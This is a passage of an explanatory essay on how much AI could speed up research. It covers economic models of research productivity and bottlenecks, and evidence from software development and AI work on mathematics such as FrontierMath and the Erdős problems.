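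He expects returns to be better than logarithmic in new fields and worse in nearly exhausted ones. There is some evidence for the first part. Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of leading contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in young ones. A hundredfold increase in people would then produce ten times as many leading contributors in a young field, but a much smaller increase in a mature one. If the number of leading contributors is a fair proxy for progress, which is uncertain, a surge would do the most good in fields too new to have reliable estimates of β.

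### Would AI escape the burden of knowledge?

Research also gets harder as knowledge accumulates, because people either study for longer, which leaves them fewer years for research, or learn a smaller part of the subject and depend on colleagues for the rest. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors were starting later, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams.

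This explanation is the most favourable to AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an AI researcher could be an expert in many fields at once, and could spend the equivalent of a million years studying a branch of mathematics that is only five years old. Every copy of that researcher would then have the knowledge without studying. If the burden of knowledge accounts for much of the historical fall in research productivity, AI researchers would face a lower β than people did, and the table understates what a surge of them could do.

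But reading everything doesn't replenish the easy ideas that earlier researchers have already found. A model also can't learn from failed experiments that nobody wrote up, or from a technician's knack for getting an unreliable instrument to work. So AI would probably gain most in fields like mathematics, where nearly all the knowledge is written down, and least in laboratory sciences. This advantage is hard to quantify because no one has worked out how much of any field's β comes from the burden of knowledge and how much from depletion.

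### When combining ideas gets easier

In the most optimistic theory, ideas never run out. In 1998, Martin Weitzman compared research to cross-pollinating plants, because new ideas mostly come from combining old ones. A hundred ideas make 4,950 possible pairs and two hundred make 19,900, so the supply of combinations grows faster than the supply of ideas. Progress then depends on how many combinations researchers can examine, and a large surge of AI labour ought to increase that number.

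*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) shows that competition could weaken the incentive automation gives firms to pursue ambitious research. In the paper's model, firms choose how different the ideas they try to combine are. Distant ideas are harder to combine, but a success adds more to knowledge and gives other researchers more to build on. The successful firm earns monopoly profits until another firm's innovation displaces it. Automation makes distant combinations relatively easier, which encourages ambitious projects. But it also helps the firm's rivals, so the monopoly ends sooner. A firm that expects to lose its monopoly quickly may prefer safer projects that give rivals less to build on.

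In the baseline simulation, firms become more ambitious until AI does about 80% of research tasks, and less ambitious after that. Knowledge growth still speeds up throughout, because small innovations arrive more often. When the simulation assumes that distant combinations pay off more and crowding is weaker, knowledge growth peaks when AI does about 70% of the tasks. Beyond that point, more automation slows progress, even though AI makes every kind of combination easier.

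Bazzichi and colleagues chose these settings without fitting them to data, so the simulation shows only that a slowdown is possible. The effect also depends on firms doing research to gain a temporary monopoly, which describes drug companies much better than university mathematicians. Other models reverse the order. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, two 2025 papers by Joshua Gans imply that moderately capable AI pushes scientists towards incremental work and only very capable AI pushes them towards novel work.

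### A century of progress in a decade

In the best-known calculation of what a very large surge would do, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how much research effort the world would need to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. They define a century of progress as a roughly 3.5-fold rise in total factor productivity, which is what 100 years of growth at the usual 1.25% a year would produce.

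With their usual λ of 0.75 and β of 2.4, effort has to jump about 21.5-fold to make progress ten times faster immediately, and then grow by 40% a year, reaching about 620 times its starting level after ten years. If effort grows smoothly from the start, it has to roughly double every year. Under the surge formula, a single jump of about 250-fold would also be enough if held for the whole decade.

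MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to supply far more than this. Their conservative scenario begins when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do, and AI effort then grows fivefold a year for a decade. In their model, this ten-million-fold increase raises productivity about 50-fold and brings more than 300 years of progress.

The margin is so large that the conclusion can hold despite large errors in most of the assumptions. The conclusion is much more sensitive to the assumption that λ stays constant. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an alternative, which they credit to Trammell, in which the rate of progress rises with the logarithm of effort. The two versions give similar results for small changes from today's level of effort. Doubling effort speeds up progress 1.7-fold in the original and 1.5-fold in the alternative, a difference that would be hard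 to detect in historical data. But a ten-million-fold increase initially speeds up progress about 180,000-fold in the original and 13-fold in the alternative.

A 13-fold speed-up is still slightly more than the 10-fold needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. But the alternative model leaves out depletion, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear once depletion is included. A further problem, which they don't mention, is that effort reaches the ten-million-fold level only at the end of the decade, so the ten years add up to about 70 years of progress even without depletion. That would still be extraordinary, but it is less than a quarter of what the original model gives.

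They also consider a shortage of laboratories and equipment. Wages make up about 70% of American research spending, so they try a version in which thinking counts for 70% of research and physical inputs, which they hold fixed, count for 30%. The initial jump then has to be nearly four times as large, and effort has to grow 43% faster after that. To be safe, they raise the required increase from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which is still far below what their conservative scenario supplies. However, this version assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. They defend this assumption by pointing out that AI could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and design the rest much better.

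MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the century of progress is an average across fields. The world could reach it with no progress in medicine or particle physics if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology advanced far enough. But they acknowledge that a fast-improving industry can shrink as a share of the economy when its products become cheap. American farming did so during the twentieth century, so its later productivity gains counted for less in the national average.

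Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* raises the separate objection that about half of the growth in output per worker comes from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest comes from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The century calculation uses total factor productivity, which already excludes the contribution of equipment but includes the other three. If researchers produce only part of the 1.25%, a surge could advance that part by a century and still raise productivity by much less than 3.5-fold.

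### Picking only the low apples

All of these calculations add AI labour to human labour as though they were the same thing. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argue that this is wrong for present-day AI. Both work at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples faster and more cheaply than a person but can't reach the top of the tree. If h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then:

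apples left = h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples per dollar. The first term represents the low apples, which both can pick, and the second represents the high apples, which only humans can pick.

Suppose robots can reach 60% of the apples and find them five times as fast per dollar as people do. Robots alone would always leave at least 40% of the apples, whatever the budget. The cheapest plan uses robots until half the apples are left and then switches to people. Reaching the halfway point this way costs about half as much as with people alone. After that, people pick the same proportion of the remaining apples per dollar as they would have without robots, so the saving is a fixed sum, however large the total budget.

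In this model, each generation of AI gives a field one jump in progress, which then returns to its usual pace until a generation that can solve harder problems arrives. A surge of effort doesn't help much, because a million AI systems of the same ability solve the same problems as a thousand, only sooner. The idea production function can't represent this because it describes the state of a field with one number, A. It therefore treats a field with only hard problems left the same as one that has made equal progress but still has plenty of easy ones.

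The evidence that Cunningham and Shetty collected by April 2026 mostly fits the model. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 77 successive records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Contestants credited AI with helping on four of the recent records. The two with reported effects saved about 1% each, while a new training method that people had devised earlier saved 21%. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a similar program over two days. About 20 worked, and together they made training roughly 11% faster. Karpathy had not found these improvements himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking.

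Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent's total contribution to such a problem is worth between a week and a month of professional work, and running the agent again doesn't add another week or month. These estimates are loose, and later systems may well contribute more. The stalls may also be hard to see in practice, because developers release new models often and each human discovery can put new discoveries within the agents' reach.

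AI could do better or worse than the model predicts. The model leaves out the help AI gives to human researchers, which could speed up work on the high apples too. It also leaves out the cost of experiments and assumes that humans can eventually reach every apple.

It is compatible with a century of progress in a decade if AI can eventually do everything that human researchers can. Then h is 1, the second term disappears, and AI labour adds to human labour. The disagreement is over what happens before that point. MacAskill and Moorhouse start their decade when AI's total contribution equals that of human researchers, but agents could briefly match that contribution by solving the easy problems in every field and then have little left to do.

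How far a field advances with each generation of AI depends on how many of its remaining problems that generation can solve. Within AI research, Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, where tests are quick and cheap, and less well at the initial training of large models, where researchers may need an expensive run to find out whether an idea works. β measures only how quickly a field has been getting harder for people, so two fields with the same β could respond very differently to the same generation of AI.

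## How far do the tasks AI cannot do hold a field back?

Fields respond differently to AI partly because a research problem takes several kinds of work, and AI may be good at only some of them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, solved a problem biologists had worked on for decades. But a company using a protein's shape to develop a cancer drug still has to find a compound that acts on the protein, make it, and test it in cells, animals and patients.

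In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models how much a field gains when AI does some of its tasks very well and others not at all. (Jones, who also studied the burden of knowledge, is a different economist from Charles Jones, who co-wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*) In the model, the gain depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the slowest tasks limit the rest.

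### Research as a list of tasks

Jones keeps the idea production function but replaces the single quantity of research effort with a list of tasks. For an economist, the list might include choosing a question, getting permission to use confidential census records, writing code, checking the results and writing the paper. People can do every task on the list. Machines can do a fraction γ of them, the automated share, and "machines" covers microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The equation becomes:

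growth rate of A = α · R · A^(−β)

R = (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output of each task, and the bottleneck parameter, θ, determines what kind of average R is. Suppose a lab's output is 1 on half of its tasks and 10 on the other half. If θ is 1, R is the ordinary average, 5.5. If θ is 0, it is the geometric average, about 3.2. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic average, about 1.8. As θ falls towards minus infinity, R approaches 1, the output of the slowest tasks. If the 10 rises to infinity, the ordinary and geometric averages become infinite, but the harmonic average rises only to 2.

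When MacAskill and Moorhouse allowed for a shortage of laboratories, they assumed that enough thinking could make up for any lack of equipment, which amounts to setting θ at 0. Jones considers only values of θ below 0, where some shortages of equipment are too severe for any amount of thinking to make up for.

The lab has a fixed budget and uses a machine only where it costs less per unit of output than a person. If a technician analyses 10 samples a day for $300, each sample costs $30. A machine that analyses 100 a day for $5,000 is ten times as fast, but each sample costs $50, so the lab keeps the technician. The automated share can therefore grow when AI gets cheaper, even if it gets no smarter.

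Cheap ideas are less useful when experiments are scarce. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that if an AI's ideas for experiments are 90% as good as those of the best researchers, a lab will use none of them, because testing an inferior idea wastes an experiment.

### What infinite productivity would buy

A hypothetical lab has a budget of $6 million, and θ is −1. Machines do half of its tasks, at $1 million per unit of output, and people do the other half, at $4 million per unit. The best plan spends on each kind of task in proportion to the square root of its unit cost, so the lab spends $2 million on machines and $4 million on people. This split matches the American and OECD statistics Jones uses, in which labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. The lab gets 2 units of machine work and 1 unit of human work,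 and their harmonic average is 1.33.

If the machines became infinitely productive, their work would cost nothing, and the whole $6 million would go to people, who would produce 1.5 units. The harmonic average of 1.5 and infinity is 3, so the lab would progress only 2.25 times as fast as before, even with perfect performance on half of its tasks. A factor of 1.5 comes from moving money to the human tasks, and another 1.5 comes from machine work no longer pulling down the average.

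The same reasoning works for any mixture of tasks. If c is the unit cost of a task, the best plan gives:

R = budget / (average of √c over all tasks)²

Spending on each task is proportional to √c, so a task that takes a tenth of the budget also contributes a tenth of the average in the brackets. Making the task free removes that tenth. If K is the share of present spending that goes on tasks AI does not make free, the result is:

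greatest possible speed-up = 1 / K²

In the example K is 2/3, and 1/(2/3)² is 2.25. For other values of θ, the exponent 2 becomes 1 − 1/θ. The table applies the formula to several cases, all of which start with a third of spending going to machines. The figures for θ = −1 in the first, second, third and last rows are Jones's own.

| Tasks AI does with infinite productivity | K | θ = −0.5 | θ = −1 | θ = −2 |
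|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of machine tasks | 83% | 1.7 | 1.44 | 1.3 |
| All machine tasks | 67% | 3.4 | 2.25 | 1.8 |
| All machine tasks, 25% of human tasks | 50% | 8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Half of machine tasks, 90% of human tasks | 23% | 79 | 18 | 9 |
| All machine tasks, 90% of human tasks | 7% | 3,375 | 225 | 58 |

The first row is probably more realistic than the second for smarter software alone, because much of the non-labour third pays for buildings, chemicals and instruments, which AI would not make free. The 225-fold figure has the same problem. It assumes infinitely productive telescopes and centrifuges as well as the automation of 90% of what researchers do, though people could easily mistake it for the effect of that automation alone. If AI can perfect only half of the machine tasks, the figure drops to 18.

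Even a 1.44-fold speed-up would matter a great deal if it lasted. It would raise growth from 1.8% a year to about 2.6%, and Jones calculates that living standards would rise about 50-fold over 150 years at that rate. At 1.8% they would rise about 15-fold. But all these speed-ups apply to the moment when AI improves, and they fade as the field gets harder. Keeping growth at 2.6% would therefore take continued improvement in AI or a growing research budget.

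### Why breadth matters more than brilliance

AI can improve by getting better at tasks machines already do or by taking over new ones. Let m be the factor by which the productivity of machine tasks rises, and ρ the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do. If machines start with half of the tasks and a third of the spending, and θ is −1, Jones's formula becomes:

speed-up = 1 / [(2 − ρ)/(3√m) + 2ρ/3]²

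If people keep all their tasks (ρ = 1), making machines ten times as productive speeds up progress 1.7-fold. Making them a hundred times as productive speeds it up 2.0-fold, and no improvement in the machines can speed it up more than 2.25-fold. The lab gets most of the possible benefit from the first tenfold improvement, because by then the machine tasks take up little of the budget and hardly slow progress.

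AI raises the limit itself when it takes over human tasks. Jones uses a tenfold speed-up as his test of "transformative" AI because the Industrial Revolution raised the growth rate about 10 to 20 times. To reach it, K has to fall to 32%. Perfecting the machine tasks lowers K only to 67%, so AI also has to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks. If it takes over less, no amount of intelligence is enough. The required intelligence drops quickly as AI takes over more. Machine productivity has to rise about a hundredfold if AI takes over 60% of human tasks, about tenfold if it takes over 80%, and only about 4.4-fold if it takes over all of them.

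The threshold depends heavily on how much AI can improve equipment. If AI can perfect only half of the machine tasks, it has to take over about 78% of human tasks to achieve a tenfold speed-up. If it can't improve any machine tasks, a tenfold speed-up is impossible even when AI does everything people now do, because the third of the budget spent on equipment limits the speed-up to ninefold.

Automating every task isn't enough on its own either. If machines took over every human task but became no more productive, progress would speed up 2.25-fold, and only because the machines in this example start out four times as cost-effective as people. Machines that were only as cost-effective as people could take over every task without speeding up progress.

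Jones assumes productivity and the automated share can change independently, but in AI research they may change together. In Tadepalli's model of that field, every improvement in technology raises AI's efficiency and shrinks the share of tasks only people can do.

### When money can't buy more of the slow task

These ceilings assume that a lab can always buy more of whatever is slow. In the 225-fold case, the money that paid people to write code and read papers moves to the remaining tenth of human tasks, so each of them gets 15 times as much as before. This alone speeds up progress 15-fold, and progress speeds up by another factor of 15 because the other tasks no longer slow it down.

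If the extra money achieves nothing, only the second factor remains and the ceiling is 1/K instead of 1/K². The 225-fold speed-up falls to 15-fold, and a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over 85% of human tasks, up from about half. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. If a tenth of a program's running time is spent on steps that must run in sequence, adding processors can make the program at most ten times as fast.

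Even where money does help, a laboratory might need years to retrain its statisticians as surgeons. Money can't make mice age faster, but it can pay for more of them. A hundred five-year trials that start together will produce a hundred results after five years. Elapsed time therefore delays a field's progress without necessarily lowering its eventual rate. It does limit the rate when each experiment depends on the result of the one before, because a field can run only two five-year trials in sequence in a decade, however many others it runs at the same time.

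### Four fields compared

The difference between tasks people can do at a computer and tasks that need physical work or waiting is large across fields.

| Field | Mostly computer work | Instruments, living subjects or waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | Choosing problems, finding proofs, checking and explaining them | Almost none |
| Software | Design, coding, automatic testing | Trials with users, tests on real hardware |
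| Drug development | Choosing a target, predicting protein shapes, designing compounds, analysing results | Making compounds, measuring proteins with microscopes and mass spectrometers, tests on cells, animals and patients |
| Particle physics | Theory, simulation, detector design, analysing collisions | Building accelerators and detectors, years of collecting data |

Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, Jones expects AI to speed up mathematics and software far more than drug development and particle physics. He does not give separate cost shares for the four fields. His one-third share for non-labour inputs is an average over all research and development, and it must be far too high for mathematics and is probably too low for particle physics.

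In mathematics and software, the last tasks left to people may be deciding what to make and checking that the result is right. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) divides a project into many small decisions and assumes that AI can't guess what a person wants in a fixed fraction of them. The person has to make those decisions, check the output and correct errors, so a project twice as large takes twice as much human effort. Better AI reduces the effort per decision, but total human effort still grows in proportion to the project's size. Much of this result follows from assuming a fixed fraction, and Liang acknowledges that an AI that learned during the project could avoid this result.

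Proof checkers and software tests can take over much of the checking, which matters because small error rates compound over long projects. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, and at 95% per step it will do so less than 1% of the time. But a program can pass all its tests and still do something nobody wanted, so software development may need human judgement for longer than proving a precisely stated conjecture will.

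In drug development, most of the waiting comes after the first idea. Dario Amodei, who is chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology, gives rough durations in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Growing cells or running a chemical reaction can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months or more, and human studies often take years, or decades if they follow long-term outcomes.

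Institutions add to the delay. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, says that a biomedical grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, if the application succeeds at all, and that recruiting people for a clinical study takes years. AI can write the application in an afternoon, but the committee will not meet any sooner. People could change the committee's timetable, though, unlike the lifespan of a mouse. Amodei notes that regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, much faster than usual, and thinks about two months would have been possible.

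Particle physicists already have many theories and too little data to choose between them. Amodei is optimistic about most of science, but he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better with the present data, though he thinks they might get a bigger accelerator built sooner. CERN took about ten years to build its Large Hadron Collider. An AI might improve the design and schedule, but excavating a tunnel and installing thousands of magnets would still take a long time unless AI also transformed construction.

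Particle physics also shows that automation can create work for people. In a published comment on the model, the economist Bronwyn Hall (2025) discusses how computers radically improved some of the field's central tasks while people continued to do a large share of the important ones. Citing her comment, Jones adds that new tools may create new tasks for people. For example, a detector that records far more collisions needs people to maintain it and decide which collisions to keep. The automated share can therefore grow more slowly than the number of tasks machines have taken over, and it can even fall.

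### How good is the evidence that θ is about −1?

The estimate comes from Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, a study of how the results of human teams depend on their members' individual records. They analysed hundreds of scientific and technological fields separately and found θ below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1. A team of one strong and one weak researcher therefore tends to perform closer to the weak one's level than the ordinary average would imply.

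Applying an estimate of θ based on weak colleagues to slow tasks is a big step. Two co-authors can often do parts of each other's work, but a statistician can't replace the patients in a trial, so θ might be lower for tasks than for people. It might also be higher, because a laboratory with years to adapt can reorganise its work around a task that remains slow. People also differ much less from each other than a person differs from an infinitely productive machine, so the study provides better evidence that θ is negative than that it is exactly −1. The exact value matters a lot for large changes. With 90% of human tasks automated, changing θ from −1 to −0.5 raises the ceiling in the table from 225 to 3,375.

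Jones also argues from existing tools. He estimates that solving the equations for one large statistical regression by hand would take him a lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute. Yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much. Telescopes and microscopes improve on human eyesight by a similarly huge factor, but astronomers still don't know what dark matter is.

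These examples make it hard to believe that θ is zero or higher, since infinite productivity at even one task would then have made progress explode. But they don't show that bottlenecks are strong. Suppose calculation took up 10% of spending on economic research before computers made it practically free. If θ is −1, progress would have become 1.23 times as fast. If θ is −0.2, meaning much weaker bottlenecks, it would have become about 1.9 times as fast. Economists would struggle to tell these cases apart, especially since it is hard to know how to measure progress in economics, as Jones (2026) concedes in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed.

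### Could AI change the list of tasks?

A more basic limitation is that the model holds the research method fixed. It estimates how quickly a lab can work through a given list of tasks, but a sufficiently good researcher might find a shorter list. Suppose a project needs eight experiments in sequence, each taking six months and followed by six months of analysis and planning. The project takes eight years. An AI that makes the analysis and planning instantaneous reduces this to four. If the AI also chooses experiments so well that two are enough, the project takes one year, even though each experiment still takes six months.

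Amodei takes a similar view of biology. He thinks people should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much and how soon being smarter helps with a task. He expects these returns to fall when something else runs short. Experiments take time, data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws, human habits and physics rule out some shortcuts. In the short run, these constraints may hold back even a data centre full of geniuses. Over time, he expects the geniuses to find ways around many of them, for instance by developing cell cultures for studying questions that now require live animals.

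Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new tools or techniques, such as CRISPR gene editing, better microscopes and cheap genome sequencing. He believes that a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several, which suggests to him that skill matters more than lengthy searching. Some of the discoveries could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes. Many successful projects were also small and unfashionable, so he doubts that they mainly needed money.

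From this he predicts that AI could produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could produce 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and too many would have to work the first time.

The historical evidence is suggestive but has other explanations. Scientists who make one big discovery attract funding, students and equipment, which help them make another. CRISPR's usefulness is also clearer in hindsight, since researchers first had to learn through experiments how bacteria use it to cut DNA. A smarter researcher in 1990 might have seen the possibility but would still have had to do those experiments.

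Amodei's argument about clinical trials is stronger. He attributes much of their slowness to drugs that barely work, because detecting a small effect takes many patients. As a rule, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Better drugs would therefore make trials smaller and recruitment faster, but they would not always shorten the follow-up. To show that a drug slows ageing, a company has to wait for people to age, unless somebody first finds an early measure, such as a blood test, that reliably predicts the long-term result. Amodei guesses that such a measure may be what research on ageing needs most.

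Simulation has a similar limit. A simulated liver can replace animal tests only after researchers have checked it against enough real livers to know when to trust it. Simulation therefore helps most in fields where scientists understand the underlying processes or already have plenty of data, and least with phenomena nobody has yet observed.

Jones and Amodei disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Amodei imagines an AI that works as a virtual biologist, which not only analyses data but also designs experiments, controls laboratory robots and instructs human technicians. If it takes over nearly everything biologists do, a tenfold speed-up is well within what the model allows. The disagreement is partly about manual work. When an AI tells a technician which cells to grow, it has automated the planning, but a human still has to grow the cells. A tenfold speed-up in biology therefore depends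 on how much of today's work is planning and analysis, how quickly robots can take over the rest, and how many experiments better planning can eliminate.

### How to measure bottlenecks field by field

Researchers could answer much of this question by measuring specific fields. Jones proposes starting with a well-defined outcome, listing the tasks that lead to it, and comparing how often AI and people succeed at each task and at what cost. The automated share is the fraction of tasks that AI does reliably and more cheaply than people do.

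The closest example he cites is PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. It divides the work into 8,316 separately graded parts, and the best system he cites completed 21%. That score is too old to describe current AI, but the method would work in other fields. However, reproducing a paper doesn't involve choosing the research question, and a benchmark for chemistry or medicine would also have to include the physical work.

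Counting tasks could be misleading. Someone who divides "run the trial" into a hundred steps and treats "find the drug" as one step will conclude that drug development is almost entirely trials. Weighting each task by its cost avoids this problem and gives K directly. The weights would still need care, because a task that costs little may consist mostly of waiting.

Many benchmarks report the percentage of questions an AI answers correctly, which is an ordinary average and implicitly sets θ at 1. That is reasonable for an exam, but Jones points out that in building a rocket, mistakes in 2% of the work can destroy the other 98%.

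To estimate θ itself, researchers would have to change how much of one task a project gets and measure the effect on the final result. They might give randomly chosen laboratories much more experimental capacity without changing their staff. The change would have to be large. If half of a project's tasks double their output, the whole project produces 1.33 times as much when θ is −1 and 1.37 times as much when it is −0.5, a difference that ordinary variation between laboratories would hide. With a tenfold increase, the figures are 1.8 and 2.3, which a reasonably large experiment could tell apart.

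## Which fields has AI sped up so far?

AI can help people finish tasks sooner, increase the number of papers or programs they produce, and make a whole field advance faster. The first two do not guarantee the third, which is the growth rate of A in the idea production function. For example, a chemist who writes papers twice as fast doesn't necessarily discover twice as much chemistry. The difference is clearest in software, where researchers have measured AI's effects at several stages between writing code and using the finished product.

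### Software: much more code, slightly more software

The best evidence on single tasks comes from randomised trials. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports three company experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those given an AI tool that suggests code completed 26% more tasks. Given the margin of error, the true gain could be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites other trials in which developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, and a study in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with it.

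Later tools have had much larger effects on the amount of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved changes to a program) by 40%, interactive coding agents brought the cumulative gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But releases of finished software rose by only about 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately and total usage didn't grow.

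Flat usage is weaker evidence than it looks because people have limited time for apps, so total usage could stay the same even if the apps became much better. Release counts can overstate progress because they give a minor update the same weight as a new product. Still, the drop from 180% to 30% is hard to explain away.

Demirer and colleagues attribute it to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. That gives a bottleneck parameter of θ = 1 − 1/0.25 = −3, whereas Jones used −1, based on a study of human teams. If AI made half of a project's present spending unnecessary, progress could speed up at most fourfold with θ = −1 and at most 2.5-fold with θ = −3. The new estimate comes from software development, so it may not apply to laboratory research, but unlike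 Jones's, it is based on AI working alongside people.

He and colleagues show where one of these bottlenecks arises. They studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which other developers normally review before merging it. Using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, the researchers found that the company reached its goal in the tenth month, at 2.09 times the baseline.

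The announcement itself had little effect. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they first used AI, and their output kept rising with experience, doubling after about nine months. After strict adjustments for company-wide changes in a given month, the gain was about 1.5-fold. The extra pull requests were larger than before, so developers did not meet the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

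Meanwhile, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated tools soon reviewed more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, so quality had not visibly suffered by April 2026. However, some problems in code take years to appear, and a company that counts merged pull requests has a reason to merge more of them. The company in the study also gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues consider their result closer to an upper bound than an average.

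Most of the gains were in newer code, with almost none in the oldest, some of which dates from 2012. So even within one field, at one company and with the same tools, AI's effect depended on how much existing work a change had to fit into. MIT Sloan reports that Demirer similarly thinks AI tools can handle a process as long as it isn't defined by technical or institutional knowledge.

### Mathematics: from test questions to open problems

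AI has improved fastest at mathematics, where models went from failing nearly all research-level test questions to answering nearly all of them in 14 months. The test, FrontierMath Tier 4, is a set of very hard problems with known but mostly secret answers, run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a score of 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the problems in a corrected set, scoring 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

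Epoch corrected and shortened the test between those dates, so the scores are not strictly comparable. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch used in 2025, along with their solutions. Neither fact comes close to explaining the rise from 5% to 97.6%. But the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so even a perfect score adds nothing new to mathematics.

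Open problems are a better test of progress. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős, picked 68 difficult and interesting ones that were still unsolved as of August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each tried every problem once, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per problem. Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

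Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, which brought its total to five solved problems. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but including failures, Epoch spent over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Astra solved one of the five on all six attempts and another on all four, while all 172 attempts at the unsolved problems failed. This resembles the apple-picking model, in which more effort from the same AI soon stops helping because the remaining problems are too hard for it. But luck also matters, because Astra solved two of the problems only once in three tries.

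These results may understate Astra's ability, because it also had to write its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than the mathematics itself. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points. The written proof took 18 pages, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result missing from Lean's library.

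According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the number of solved problems had risen to 17 of the 68 two months after Epoch published its first results. This count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from a single OpenAI release.

### What OpenAI's 722 manuscripts contain

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results across most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model fully solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result on roughly 9% of them.

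According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, each result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost about as much, the full cost was $1,000 to $11,000 per result, still far less than a year of a mathematician's time.

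The success rate depends on who chose the problems. OpenAI had reported a 45% rate for an earlier batch. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that several mathematicians found some of the questions so specialised that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, and suggested that the model had generated them itself. A model that generates its own questions may produce more of the kind it can answer, so its successes are weaker evidence of how quickly it could solve the problems mathematicians care about most. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the list of failures as well, which would help show whether this happened.

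Some of the results are clearly important, regardless of who chose them. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians had been trying for over a century to show that the zeros all lie on one line, but had ruled them out only in a narrowing sliver of the surrounding strip. The new proof rules them out in a quarter of the strip. It has a complete Lean version, and Leech and colleagues cite follow-up work that already builds on it.

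Others contain mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated one argument and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. It also revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal at the frontier of mathematics. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable, but some to contain serious errors. He worries mainly about the 58% of results without a Lean proof.

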